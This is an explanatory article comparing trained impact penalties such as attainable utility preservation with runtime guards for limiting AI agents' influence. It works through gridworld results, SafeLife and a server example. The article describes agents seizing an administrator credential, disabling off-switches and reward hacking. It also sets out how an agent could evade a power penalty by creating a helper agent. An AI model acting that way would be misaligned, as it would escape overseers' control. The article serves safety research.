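# Limiting AI influence: penalties in training compared with guards at deployment

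## What limiting an AI system's influence means, and where a limit can be placed

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions, such as running a command or sending a payment, to carry out a task. It needs some access to do this, such as to files, accounts and perhaps a budget. The same access lets it do things nobody asked for, and it can often gain more access as it works. Developers can limit both during training or at deployment. Training can make the agent less inclined to acquire wide access, spend resources or take irreversible actions. At deployment, software around the agent can block such actions even if the agent tries to take them.

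Developers increasingly use both penalties in training and guards at deployment. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, describes layers of safeguards in training, in the deployed product, and in monitoring after release. If one layer fails, another may still prevent the harm. How much any one layer adds depends on exactly what it limits, and specifying that requires a few terms.

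### How an agent learns what to do

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns from scores on its own attempts. At each step the agent is in a state, which is the condition of its surroundings, and takes an action that leads to a new state. A policy is the rule that links states to actions. For an agent built on a language model, the policy is in effect the model, which turns the text it receives into the next command. The reward is a number that scores the result.

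Researchers often write this down as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function R. The value of a policy π, starting from state s₀, is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards shrunk by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1:

V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

An optimal policy is one with the highest possible value.

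The objective is the quantity that training pushes the agent to increase. In the simplest case it is the total reward, though developers can add or subtract other terms. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that actions that raised the objective become more likely. Deployment is the use of the model on real tasks, usually with no reward and with the weights fixed. After training ends, a penalty in the objective can therefore affect the model's behavior only through any tendencies it produced during training.

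### Influence, power and side effects

An agent's influence is both the effect it has on the world and the effect its access and resources would let it have, and one can be large while the other is small.

A side effect is a change the agent causes that its task did not call for. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagine a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but the robot could also damage the walls and electrical sockets, and listing everything in the room that it could damage may not be feasible.

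Power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, whether or not anyone uses it. Money is power in this sense, as Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, point out, because it helps with so many goals, and a person in handcuffs has little power because most goals are now harder to pursue. They turn this into a measurement by averaging over goals. Draw a reward function at random, work out the best value the agent could reach from its present state under that function, and take the average over many such draws. After a correction for the reward of the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, the formula is:

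POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[ V\*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

V\* is the value of an optimal policy, and the average E runs over reward functions. Suppose the reward of each state is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent stuck forever in one state has power 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has power 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The calculation does not depend on what the agent later does.

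Amodei and colleagues give an example of power that goes unused. A cleaning robot carries a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, though it never intends to use the water there. Even if the robot spills nothing and so causes no side effect, most people would rather it had left the bucket outside.

Turner and colleagues also proved that in many environments, including many where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. The theorem concerns optimal policies, and trained models are not optimal, so it does not establish that any actual agent will accumulate access. It does give a reason to doubt that a harmless task is enough to keep an agent restrained.

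No single measure we have captures influence well. Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how precisely an agent's possible actions determine what happens next. An agent locked in a small room scores lower than one with a key, which seems right. But a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses counts for only one bit, because the agent can only press it or not. If an onlooker writes down everything the agent does, the score rises to its maximum, even if the notes have little effect. A crude penalty on empowerment could also lead an agent to smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

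### A server that is running out of space

Suppose an agent has to free space on a server that several people share, and its reward grows with the space it frees. It has four choices.

| Choice | What the agent does | Reward | Side effect | Power gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Leaves the server as it is | 0 | None | None |
| A | Deletes its own temporary files | 6 | None | None |
| B | Deletes its own temporary files and a colleague's archive | 10 | The colleague loses the archive | None |
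| C | Takes an administrator credential, frees as much space as B and keeps the access | 10 | No one loses a file they need | Control of the whole server |

In C, we assume that the space comes from old system logs that nobody needs. A person who checked the files afterwards would find nothing wrong. The change is in what the agent could later do to any file on the machine.

The people who run the server want A, but A earns 4 points less reward than B or C, which earn the same. A limit has to put A ahead of both without leading the agent to do nothing, which would harm no one but leave the server full.

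A trained limit is any restraint on influence that the agent learns in training. The developers might use an impact penalty, which they subtract from the objective in proportion to how much the agent changes the world or its own power. To work, the penalty must lower the scores of B and C by more than their 4-point lead. Or the developers might train the agent on human ratings that mark behaviour like B and C as bad. If either method succeeds, the agent picks A when it arrives at the server, even though the archive and the credential are both within reach and nothing else prevents it from choosing B or C.

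A runtime guard is a mechanism outside the model that allows, blocks or alters its actions while the model is in use. It removes some options and leaves the model to choose among the rest. On the server, the guard could be a small program that checks whether the agent's account owns a file before any deletion goes through, plus permissions that deny the agent access to the credential. The agent may still be inclined towards B, but if it issues both deletions, the guard blocks the second and only A is carried out. If the agent tries C, blocking the credential means that no space is freed, and the agent may then fall back on A, give up or try something else.

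The owner check is a fixed-rule guard because its decision follows from facts that a program can look up. A judging guard instead relies on a classifier, a language model or a person to make a judgement that could be wrong, such as whether the colleague still needs the archive.

### Bostrom and Carlsmith on motives and options

This division predates today's AI agents. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated the control of advanced AI as a hard version of what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another but has different interests and better information. He divided the remedies into two groups.

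Capability control limits what a system can do. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of a chapter by Bostrom, lists several methods, including boxing (minimal contact with the outside world), incentives, stunting (weaker faculties or less information) and tripwires (tests that shut the system down if it crosses some boundary). Bostrom had doubts about all of these. According to an account on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, too much stunting leaves only dumb software, while too little leaves a system that can overcome its handicap.

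Motivation selection shapes what the system is trying to do. *Superintelligence 14*, from the same reading group, gives four methods, and one of them, "domesticity", is the forerunner of trained limits on influence. Bostrom reasoned that nobody could specify good behaviour for every situation, but that someone might manage it for one narrow situation. Developers could then aim for a system whose goals keep it "acting on a small scale, within a narrow context", as quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014). The same blog post notes that the system's understanding of a small impact has to match ours. Deleting one archive is a small change if the system counts files, but a large one to us if that archive was the only copy of ten years' work.

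Bostrom thought the question was which set of methods suits a given situation, and that set can draw on more than one family. *Superintelligence 14* mentions one natural pairing, the physical containment of a domestic system, which would also have no motive to escape.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a similar line between motivation control, which shapes an agent's motivations, and option control, which shapes its options. His main addition is an account of how the two combine. For example, whether an employee hacks the payment system to steal $10 million depends on how content she is in her job, how much she wants the money if it means a life on the run, how much she minds lying and stealing, how likely she is to succeed, and how much she fears getting caught. An employer can try to influence any of these factors. Societies likewise make crime difficult and teach children that it is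 wrong. Carlsmith thinks that discussion of AI has focused too much on two extremes: motives so good that people could trust an AI with any amount of power, and containment so strong that it would hold against an AI with the worst motives.

Some arithmetic on the server example supports his point. Suppose a guard stops C three times in ten, and a blocked attempt ends the task with no reward. C is then worth 7 on average, still more than A. If there is no guard, but training has made the agent treat any attempt on the credential as a loss of 2 points, C is worth 8. With both limits in place, C is worth 5, which is less than A, although neither limit would have been enough alone. This assumes that the agent weighs expected reward and has a fair idea of the odds, and real agents may do neither.

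### Why the line does not fall between training and deployment

It is tempting to equate motivation control with training and option control with deployment. The match is rough at best.

Training can take options away. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith notes that an agent's options depend on its capabilities as well as its surroundings, so he counts "unlearning", the removal of particular knowledge or skills from a model, as option control. An agent that doesn't know how administrator credentials work cannot carry out C, however large the reward. Developers may not be able to produce such ignorance on purpose, though. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering harmful material out of the training data shows promise, apparently more against complex harms such as help with weapons than against simple ones such as offensive text. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety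 and Security*, a plan from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) were less hopeful about removing a dangerous capability entirely. They said this had proved elusive and might also remove too much useful ability. An agent that manages disks on the server, for example, can hardly remain ignorant of file permissions.

People can also change what an agent has reason to do during deployment without blocking anything. Bostrom imagined a system whose final goal is to receive reward tokens, which are secret strings of numbers. The first token supplies 99% of all the utility the system could ever get, the second 99% of what remains, and so on, so that distant rewards hardly count. If misbehaviour always carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, and cooperation less than 1%, a system that maximises utility will cooperate. Bostrom classed this as capability control. The IEET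 account calls the label confusing because the method seems to overlap with motivation selection. The complaint is fair, because the tokens influence only a system designed to pursue them. Carlsmith would count better rewards for good behaviour as option control, because they change what the agent can get without changing its motives.

Shah and colleagues draw a distinction that is easier to apply, between model-level and system-level mitigations. Model-level mitigations change the model, either by improving its aims or by suppressing a capability. System-level mitigations, such as monitoring and access control, surround the model and should prevent severe harm even if it knowingly acts against its developers' intentions. This approach borrows from computer security, where a firm has to protect itself against an untrusted insider. The terms "trained limit" and "runtime guard" follow the same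 distinction. A trained limit is a restraint within the model, and a runtime guard is one outside it, regardless of when either was added.

### Borderline cases

In most doubtful cases, two thought experiments can show whether a system has a runtime guard, a trained limit, or both. If the model issued a forbidden command and something stopped it, there is a runtime guard. If someone copied the model to a machine without the surrounding software and the restraint remained, there is a trained limit.

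An instruction in the prompt, the text a model receives at the start of its work, belongs with the trained limits, even though an operator writes it at deployment, as with a guard. An instruction such as "Delete only your own files" restrains the model only through its trained tendency to follow instructions, and it can't block the command if the model tries to delete someone else's archive. That tendency stays with the model across deployments, while the instruction applies only where an operator includes it. One should therefore expect an instruction to hold about as well as the trained limits do.

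A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as "acceptable" and "forbidden". A classifier that reads the agent's commands and blocks some of them is a judging guard, even though it is trained, because it acts on the agent's behavior from outside. Its training still matters, because Amodei and colleagues warned that safety checks which depend on trained systems may fail silently and unpredictably on data unlike their training data. Some monitors, which Shah and colleagues include among their system-level measures, use the agent's internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs. These monitors are also guards, but one built for a particular model would probably be of little use on another.

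Developers can also switch a guard on during training. If it only blocks the deletion of the archive, the agent learns in an environment where B never works. It may develop some reluctance that would outlast the guard, or it may learn only that the attempt wastes time. If the developers also subtract reward whenever the guard blocks something, the guard helps produce a trained limit too. Shah and colleagues are wary of this second use because a monitor that feeds into the training signal could lead the agent to hide the bad behaviour instead of dropping it. They suggest that developers may want to monitor training without training on the results.

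A model may learn to ask a person before it deletes anyone else's files. This is a trained limit, because the model asks only when it treats the deletion as something to ask about. Without a guard in the software, the model could still delete the files without waiting for a reply. A guard would hold every such deletion until a person approves it, and would work just as well on a model that never asked.

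### Unfamiliar situations and stronger agents

A limit that secures A today, on a familiar server with a familiar model, can stop doing so for two different reasons.

One problem is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a limit and those in which it has to work. Amodei and colleagues write these as probability distributions, p₀ and p\*, and want a system that often performs well on p\* and can detect when it is performing badly. Their cleaning robot does neither when it brings harsh factory-floor chemicals into an office, or meets its first office pet and tries to wash it with soap. The server agent might have learned restraint on machines where every file carries its owner's name, and then be deployed on one where old archives are in a shared folder with no owner's name. Distribution shift also affects guards. An owner check would wrongly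 attribute the archive to the agent if the colleague had saved it from the agent's account.

The other reason is capability gain, an increase in what the agent can do, through wider knowledge, longer plans or better use of tools. The server stays exactly as it was. A stronger model finds a further choice, D, which frees more space than A and which neither the penalty nor the guard covers, because nobody thought of it. (At the far end of this process lies Carlsmith's worry about strategies that people could neither foresee nor recognise.)

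Distribution shift and capability gain need separate tests, because either can happen without the other. Running the same model on a different server tests for distribution shift, and running a different model on the original server tests for capability gain. The results can differ, since an owner check can fail with even the weakest agent on a badly organised server and hold with a much stronger agent on a tidy one. Outside the laboratory, the two changes tend to happen together. Bengio and colleagues observe that as systems become more capable and act with more autonomy, people can deploy them in more diverse environments, which gives attackers new openings if safeguards from training do not carry over. So when a new model misbehaves in a new setting, we cannot tell from the failure alone which change caused it.

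## Penalising impact in the objective

An impact penalty charges the agent for change in general, so that developers don't have to list every harm in advance.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the idea as a utility function:

U = u − μR

The function u scores the task, R measures the AI's impact, and μ is the penalty weight, which most later papers write as λ. Armstrong and Levinstein had very powerful systems in mind, such as a spam-filtering AI that could achieve its goal by shutting down the internet. With a good R, the same AI would filter a few more messages and otherwise leave the world roughly as it was.

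### Why the task reward needs an upper limit

The formula fails if u has no upper limit. Suppose u counts paperclips, and taking over a factory adds a penalty of a million points. The AI will take over the factory if that yields more than a million extra paperclips. A larger μ only raises the number of paperclips needed to make the takeover worthwhile.

If u always lies between 0 and 1, doing nothing scores at least 0 because it has no impact. Any plan with μR above 1 scores less than 0 however well it does the task, so the AI will never choose a plan with an impact greater than 1/μ. Armstrong and Levinstein also wanted scores close to the maximum to be fairly easy to reach. They put no limit on R, so that more impact always increases the penalty.

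Their R compares a world in which the AI comes on (X) with a world in which it doesn't (¬X). At the level of atoms, these two worlds always differ. They therefore proposed describing the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is then the largest difference that the AI makes to the probability of any combination V of their values:

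R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

The impact penalty uses probabilities because small acts can have large effects that nobody could foresee. If the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter who then swings a close election, the effect is large, but the AI could not have predicted it, so it should hardly count.

Nobody is likely to write out a billion such facts. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, worked with a version that a reinforcement learning agent can train on. At each step the agent receives:

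r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ · d(sₜ₊₁ ; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward, s′ is a baseline state, and d measures how far the actual state is from that baseline. They preferred a penalty to an outright ban on irreversible changes because some tasks need them. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so the reward for the omelette has to be able to outweigh the penalty for breaking them. The penalty for breaking a vase, however, should outweigh the benefit of saving a few seconds by walking through it. The designer has to choose the baseline, the distance measure and the penalty's weight, λ.

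### Choosing the baseline

The obvious baseline is the starting state, the world as the agent found it. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a tiny simulated world in which an agent moves from square to square. In their gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent is rewarded for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly without touching the dish. On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 means taking the dish off the belt, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents with a starting-state baseline and either of the two more refined measures described below scored 0. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state, so the penalty gave the agents a reason to prevent the meal. Researchers call this failure interference, because the agent stops changes that others are making.

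The inaction baseline, which is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing from the start, avoids this problem. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent isn't penalised for the meal. But this baseline causes trouble when the agent's job is to change what would have happened. In a second gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Under several of the penalties, the agent took the vase off, collected the points, and then put the vase back on the belt to break, a behaviour called offsetting. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent would keep losing points for the rest of the episode if it left the vase intact. The server agent would likewise have a reason to fill the disk up again once it had its reward.

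Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed a baseline called stepwise inaction that deals with both failures. It compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalised once for moving the vase, when it earns the reward, and from then on the rescued vase is part of the baseline. Every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tried with this baseline passed both the sushi test and the vase test.

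On its own, the stepwise inaction baseline misses delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline, so the agent is not penalised. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which requires a simulator to play out the futures with and without the action, assuming the agent does nothing further.

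A harder problem is that stepwise inaction gives the agent no reason to clean up after itself. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which could let in wind that knocks over a vase. The agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. Here we want the agent to offset its effect, because opening the door is only a means to the task, whereas rescuing the vase from the conveyor belt was the task itself. Neither baseline distinguishes the two cases.

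Krakovna and a different set of co-authors later suggested returning to the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done, so that it would lose reward by putting the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent this may also outweigh the penalty for other damage. Many tasks also have no clear moment of completion, and an agent that earns reward at every further step has a reason to avoid shutdown. Lindner and colleagues would rather use a causal model of the environment to protect the consequences of the goal and let the agent undo everything else. That seems the right distinction, but they could see how to draw it only for tasks with a definite goal state. Offsetting therefore remains only partly solved, though interference has a fairly good solution.

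Doing nothing can also be dangerous, as when a car on a winding road would crash. The crash would spill the coffee anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. The designer could replace "do nothing" with "keep following the road", but would need a new default for each kind of task. The server agent can usually stop safely, though perhaps not halfway through moving a database.

### Choosing the measure

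The simplest impact measure counts differences in the state of the world. It gives much the same score to a box slid across the room as to one wedged permanently into a corner, and it ignores what the differences mean to people. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The AI would prefer a reaction that releases a little toxic waste to one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. Adjusting the penalty's weight, λ, doesn't help, because the measure ranks the two reactions in the wrong order.

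Another option is to penalise empowerment, the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and the state that follows. If an agent can delete or keep each of eight files, it can produce 2⁸ outcomes and has eight bits of empowerment. A credential that covers a thousand files would raise that to a thousand bits, so the penalty would discourage C. But the choice to delete or keep a file counts for one bit whether the file is an empty log or an archive of ten years' work, and so does Amodei and colleagues' example of a button that cuts off power to a million houses. Turner and colleagues add that the result depends too much on how the designer encodes the actions. Penalising only losses of empowerment doesn't work either. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if the agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, its empowerment could stay the same, and it would incur no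 penalty for the loss of the sushi.

Their own measure starts from reachability, or how easily an agent can get from state x to state y:

reach(x; y) = max over π of E[ γᴺ ]

N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get there. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never arrive. A designer could simply penalise the agent for making the baseline state hard to reach, with d = 1 − reach(s; s′). But this penalty hits its maximum of 1 after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase may as well break a hundred. Relative reachability averages the loss over all the states the agent could otherwise have reached:

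d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max( reach(s′; x) − reach(s; x), 0 )

Suppose the only things that can change in a room are three vases, each whole or broken, and we ignore how long changes take (γ = 1). The room has 2³ = 8 possible states, and the agent can reach all of them while every vase is whole. The penalty is the fraction of these states it can no longer reach. Breaking one vase leaves four reachable, for a penalty of 4/8, and breaking all three leaves one, for a penalty of 7/8. Krakovna and colleagues tested penalties in a gridworld where the quickest route to the goal pushes a box permanently into a corner. Agents with the simple penalty scored 0 whatever the baseline, and agents with relative reachability scored close to 1.

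The exact formula requires computing how reachable every state is from every other, which is infeasible outside toy worlds. In this form it also counts only losses, so the agent isn't penalised for gaining options. That is a serious gap if we want to limit power, since C on the server is almost entirely a gain.

### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, addresses both weaknesses. Turner and colleagues replaced the complete list of states with a short list of auxiliary goals. These are extra reward functions that the agent is not supposed to pursue on the job, and that serve only to measure its options. For each auxiliary goal Rᵢ, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then did its best at that goal. With N goals, and ∅ for doing nothing, the agent trains on:

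R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · (1/N) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The penalty is the average absolute change, compared with doing nothing, in how well the agent could pursue the auxiliary goals. (The 2019 version sums the changes and divides by the agent's total prospects if it does nothing, so that the units of the auxiliary goals don't matter.)

The case for AUP is that very different goals tend to depend on the same things. Damaging a factory machine, for example, interferes with making every kind of widget it could have made. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a few arbitrary goals will therefore probably also preserve its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have given it, which would let them correct their mistake.

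The penalty uses the absolute value of the change in the agent's prospects so that it also applies when an agent prevents its own shutdown. Preventing shutdown improves the agent's prospects on nearly every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply.

On the server, the two auxiliary goals might be to produce any file someone asks for and to run as many computing jobs as possible. Here are some made-up values of Q for each choice.

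| Auxiliary goal | Nothing | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produce any file on request | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Run as many jobs as possible | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| **Average absolute change** | **0** | **0.1** | **0.5** | **0.9** |

A frees some space, which helps a little with the jobs. B frees more but loses the archive. C destroys nothing anyone needs but still gets the largest penalty, because control of the server helps with both goals. If the formula counted only losses, C's penalty would be zero, and its reward of 10 would put it ahead of A at any λ.

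### Setting the weight

Subtracting λ times these penalties from the rewards gives the agent's scores.

| λ | Nothing | A | B | C | The agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 10 | B or C |
| 8 | 0 | 5.2 | 6 | 2.8 | B |
| 12 | 0 | 4.8 | 4 | −0.8 | A |
| 70 | 0 | −1 | −25 | −53 | Nothing |

At λ = 8, the agent avoids the credential but still deletes the archive. A scores higher than B when 6 − 0.1λ > 10 − 0.5λ, which happens above λ = 10. Above λ = 60, the penalty on A exceeds its reward of 6, and the agent does nothing. The useful range is 10 to 60. The upper limit on reward also helps. If no plan can earn more than 10, then at λ = 12 no plan with a penalty above 0.83, before multiplying by λ, can beat doing nothing. This includes plans nobody has thought of, provided that the measure gives them the right penalty.

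A designer could miss even a range as wide as 10 to 60, because they have to find it without knowing any of these numbers. The natural method is to start with a λ so large that the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent begins to work. Armstrong and Levinstein thought this unsafe, because the designer might lower λ a million times with no visible result, then jump over the safe range into dangerous behaviour on the next step.

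There may be no safe range for λ. Suppose a cruder measure gave B, which deletes the archive, a penalty of 0.15. The agent would then prefer A to B only when λ is above 80, but would prefer A to doing nothing only when λ is below 60. As the designer lowered λ, the agent would do nothing until λ fell to about 67, and would then delete the archive. A safe range exists only if the ratio of B's penalty to A's is larger than the ratio of their rewards, which is 10 to 6.

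Designers may also leave the safe range without realising it, because an agent may foresee long-term effects that they can't (Naiff and Goel, 2023, *Low-impact agency*). One alternative is to fix a budget for impact and adjust λ during training to keep the agent within it. In the server example, any budget from 0.1 up to just under 0.5 would select A.

### AUP in five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, each built around one kind of mistake. In Options, the quick route pushes a crate into a corner, and in Damage it runs into a person. In Correction, the agent is about to be shut down and can disable the off-switch. Offset uses the vase on the conveyor belt, and in Interference the agent could block a pallet on its way to a person. The agent earned 1 point for completing the task and lost 2 on a hidden score if it made the mistake. The standard set-up used 30 auxiliary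 goals, each of which assigned random rewards to states, so none of them concerned crates, people or switches. The researchers set λ to 0.67 and then changed one design choice at a time.

| Version | Gridworlds it failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Correction, Offset |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Correction, Interference |
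| AUP, inaction baseline | Offset |
| AUP, losses only | Correction |
| AUP, one-step comparison | Correction |
| AUP, stepwise baseline with rollouts | None |

Most of these failures are expected from the arguments about baselines and measures, but the one-step version failed for a subtler reason. The agent had two chances to disable the switch, so it could do nothing at the first and still use the second. An auxiliary goal might, for example, give 1 point for every step the agent stays on. With the discount rate of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, staying on indefinitely is worth 250 points. A one-step comparison penalises the agent by only 1 point for disabling the switch, because doing nothing for one step just delays the same plan.

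Random auxiliary goals worked surprisingly well, and five were enough in the Options environment. The penalty weight λ had much the same effect as it did on the server. When λ was small, the side effects came back. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and every chance of pursuing the auxiliary goals, which made finishing worth 1 − λ.

These worlds are very small, with a few dozen states and one possible mistake each, so the results are only a proof of concept. Correction is the closest of the five to C, because the agent has to give up a chance to keep its power. Five of the seven versions failed it.

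### AUP in SafeLife

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) observed that side-effect research had mostly stayed in worlds small enough for an agent to store a separate value for every state in a table. SafeLife is a much harder test. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built it on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have, and a small disturbance can spread chaotically. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), they wrote that AUP and similar measures needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments.

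Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) got AUP to work there with a single auxiliary goal in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, the agent learned to estimate how much of this reward it could collect. It then trained on the real task with the penalty for 3.9 million steps, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. For comparison, other agents trained with the same algorithm, PPO, on the task reward alone. The side-effect score measured how much an agent had disturbed patterns of green cells, which did not affect its reward.

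| Task | Reward, compared with PPO | Side effects, compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns (easy) | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

Agents with a plain penalty on differences from the starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP agents in the second and fourth tasks, but earned less reward. In the third task, where the world changes by itself, these agents wandered about and usually earned nothing.

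Some of the results are hard to explain. More auxiliary goals had reduced side effects in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife one goal worked well and four or eight worked poorly. Results also varied with the set of levels, and in the main comparison the researchers tested agents on their training levels. Side effects tended to rise when the agents trained on more levels, though AUP agents still caused fewer than PPO agents. The agent became more cautious at a final λ of 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values. The side-effect score counts only green cells, so the experiment covers choices like B but not C. Turner and colleagues warned that developers "should not blindly rely on even a well-tested side effect penalty".

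### The subagent problem

AUP measures the options of one agent, but that agent could arrange for another agent to hold the power. Armstrong showed how in the post *Appendix*. A robot in a very long corridor earns its reward by pressing a distant blue button. Every three squares, an alcove contains a device that would let the robot teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. The one auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting.

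The robot's ability to pursue the red button depends on its distance from the nearest teleporter, which is two moves at the start. Stepping closer increases that ability and stepping away reduces it, and AUP penalises both. AUP works so far, since with a large enough λ the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from a teleporter, and presses the blue button without ever taking the power.

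Now let the robot build a second robot from materials within reach. It stays two moves from a teleporter while it builds, so it pays nothing. Then it does nothing for ever. The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing, and when the action is to do nothing, the two terms are identical:

|Qᵢ(s, ∅) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| = 0

The first robot's penalty is zero at every later step, whatever the second robot does. The second robot walks to the teleporter, becomes powerful, and presses the blue button. This plan is better for the first robot if walking to the button would take at least three turns longer than building the second robot. The inaction baseline doesn't reliably prevent this workaround either, because a powerful helper can adjust the first robot's prospects until the penalty is small, for instance by partly dismantling the first robot. A software agent can create a helper with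 one command, by starting another program.

Naiff and Goel point out that a subagent gets round a limit on gaining abilities, but not a limit on losing them. The penalty would therefore still protect the colleague's archive, but would no longer prevent something like C. They add that persuading a person to act would work as well as building a machine. Armstrong and Levinstein's R avoids the problem because it compares whole worlds, regardless of who caused a change, but R is hard to compute.

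In the discussion under Armstrong's post, one reader objected that a helper able to weaken the first robot would change that robot's prospects, so building it should incur a large penalty. Armstrong replied that this depends on whether the agent is smart enough to find a way of building the helper that avoids the penalty. Turner accepted the problem, which he described as an agent making the formal measure of its power diverge from its actual power, and called it the main open challenge for impact measures. He thought it should be possible to define an agent's power more robustly. That is a reasonable hope, but the penalty on power is still weakest against the agents that are best at planning around it.

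### From small games to language models

Researchers have since tried other measures. In their review, Naiff and Goel describe one that rewards the agent for remaining able to do possible future tasks. Another penalises the agent at each step for the change in its distance from the baseline. These penalties cancel out along the way, so the total depends only on where the agent ends up. Naiff and Goel themselves suggest having people rate how much impact various actions have, and training a classifier on the ratings. They think this may be easier than teaching an AI human values, since people who disagree about whether an invasion is justified will still agree that it matters a great deal. Another advantage is that overestimating impact only reduces performance somewhat. They concede that a model might learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

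*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies AUP's penalty to language-model agents, but at deployment. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a score U. Overseers, which can be smaller models or simple checks, also score each action. The penalty Δ is the sum of the differences between their scores for that action and for a cautious default, such as doing nothing. Software outside the agent then picks the action with the highest U − λΔ. In the terms used here, this is a runtime guard, and a judging guard when the overseers are models.

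The method also takes the choice of λ out of the designer's hands. After each action, the software records a loss ℓ, between 0 and 1, for any harm done, and updates the weight:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

The designer chooses α, the rate of violations to tolerate, and η, the size of the adjustments to λ. If α is 0.05 and η is 1, a full violation raises λ by 0.95 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.05, so λ holds steady when one action in twenty is a violation. Overman and Bayati proved that the long-run rate of violations is no higher than α, even in situations chosen by an adversary, as long as a large enough λ always leads to safe behaviour. On a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, weak overseers held back a stronger agent that was deliberately working against them. The violation rates there and in a set of text games were close to the targets.

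This is real progress on the weight, but the guarantee only limits how often violations happen. Limiting them to one in twenty doesn't help much if a single violation can destroy the only copy of an archive. The software also needs to learn of each violation afterwards, and C would leave no damage for it to find.

Language models still make the kind of mistake these penalties were meant to prevent. The box-pushing gridworld comes from AI Safety Gridworlds, a set that DeepMind researchers published in 2017. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the set into text and gave it to four models without explaining the tasks or the safety rules. On the box task, all four scored higher on the visible reward than on the hidden measure, which accounts for side effects. Out of about 45, GPT-5-mini got 41.2 on the visible reward and 34.8 on the hidden measure, while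 Qwen3-235B-Thinking got 32.3 and 22.8. These are older models, and the gaps were larger on some of the other tasks. Çağatan and Zhao did not test an impact penalty, so their results don't show whether AUP would fix the problem.

### Specifying restraint and instilling it

Even with a perfect formula for low impact, developers would still have to train a model that behaves accordingly. The behaviour a model learns in training can differ from the behaviour that scores best under the formula.

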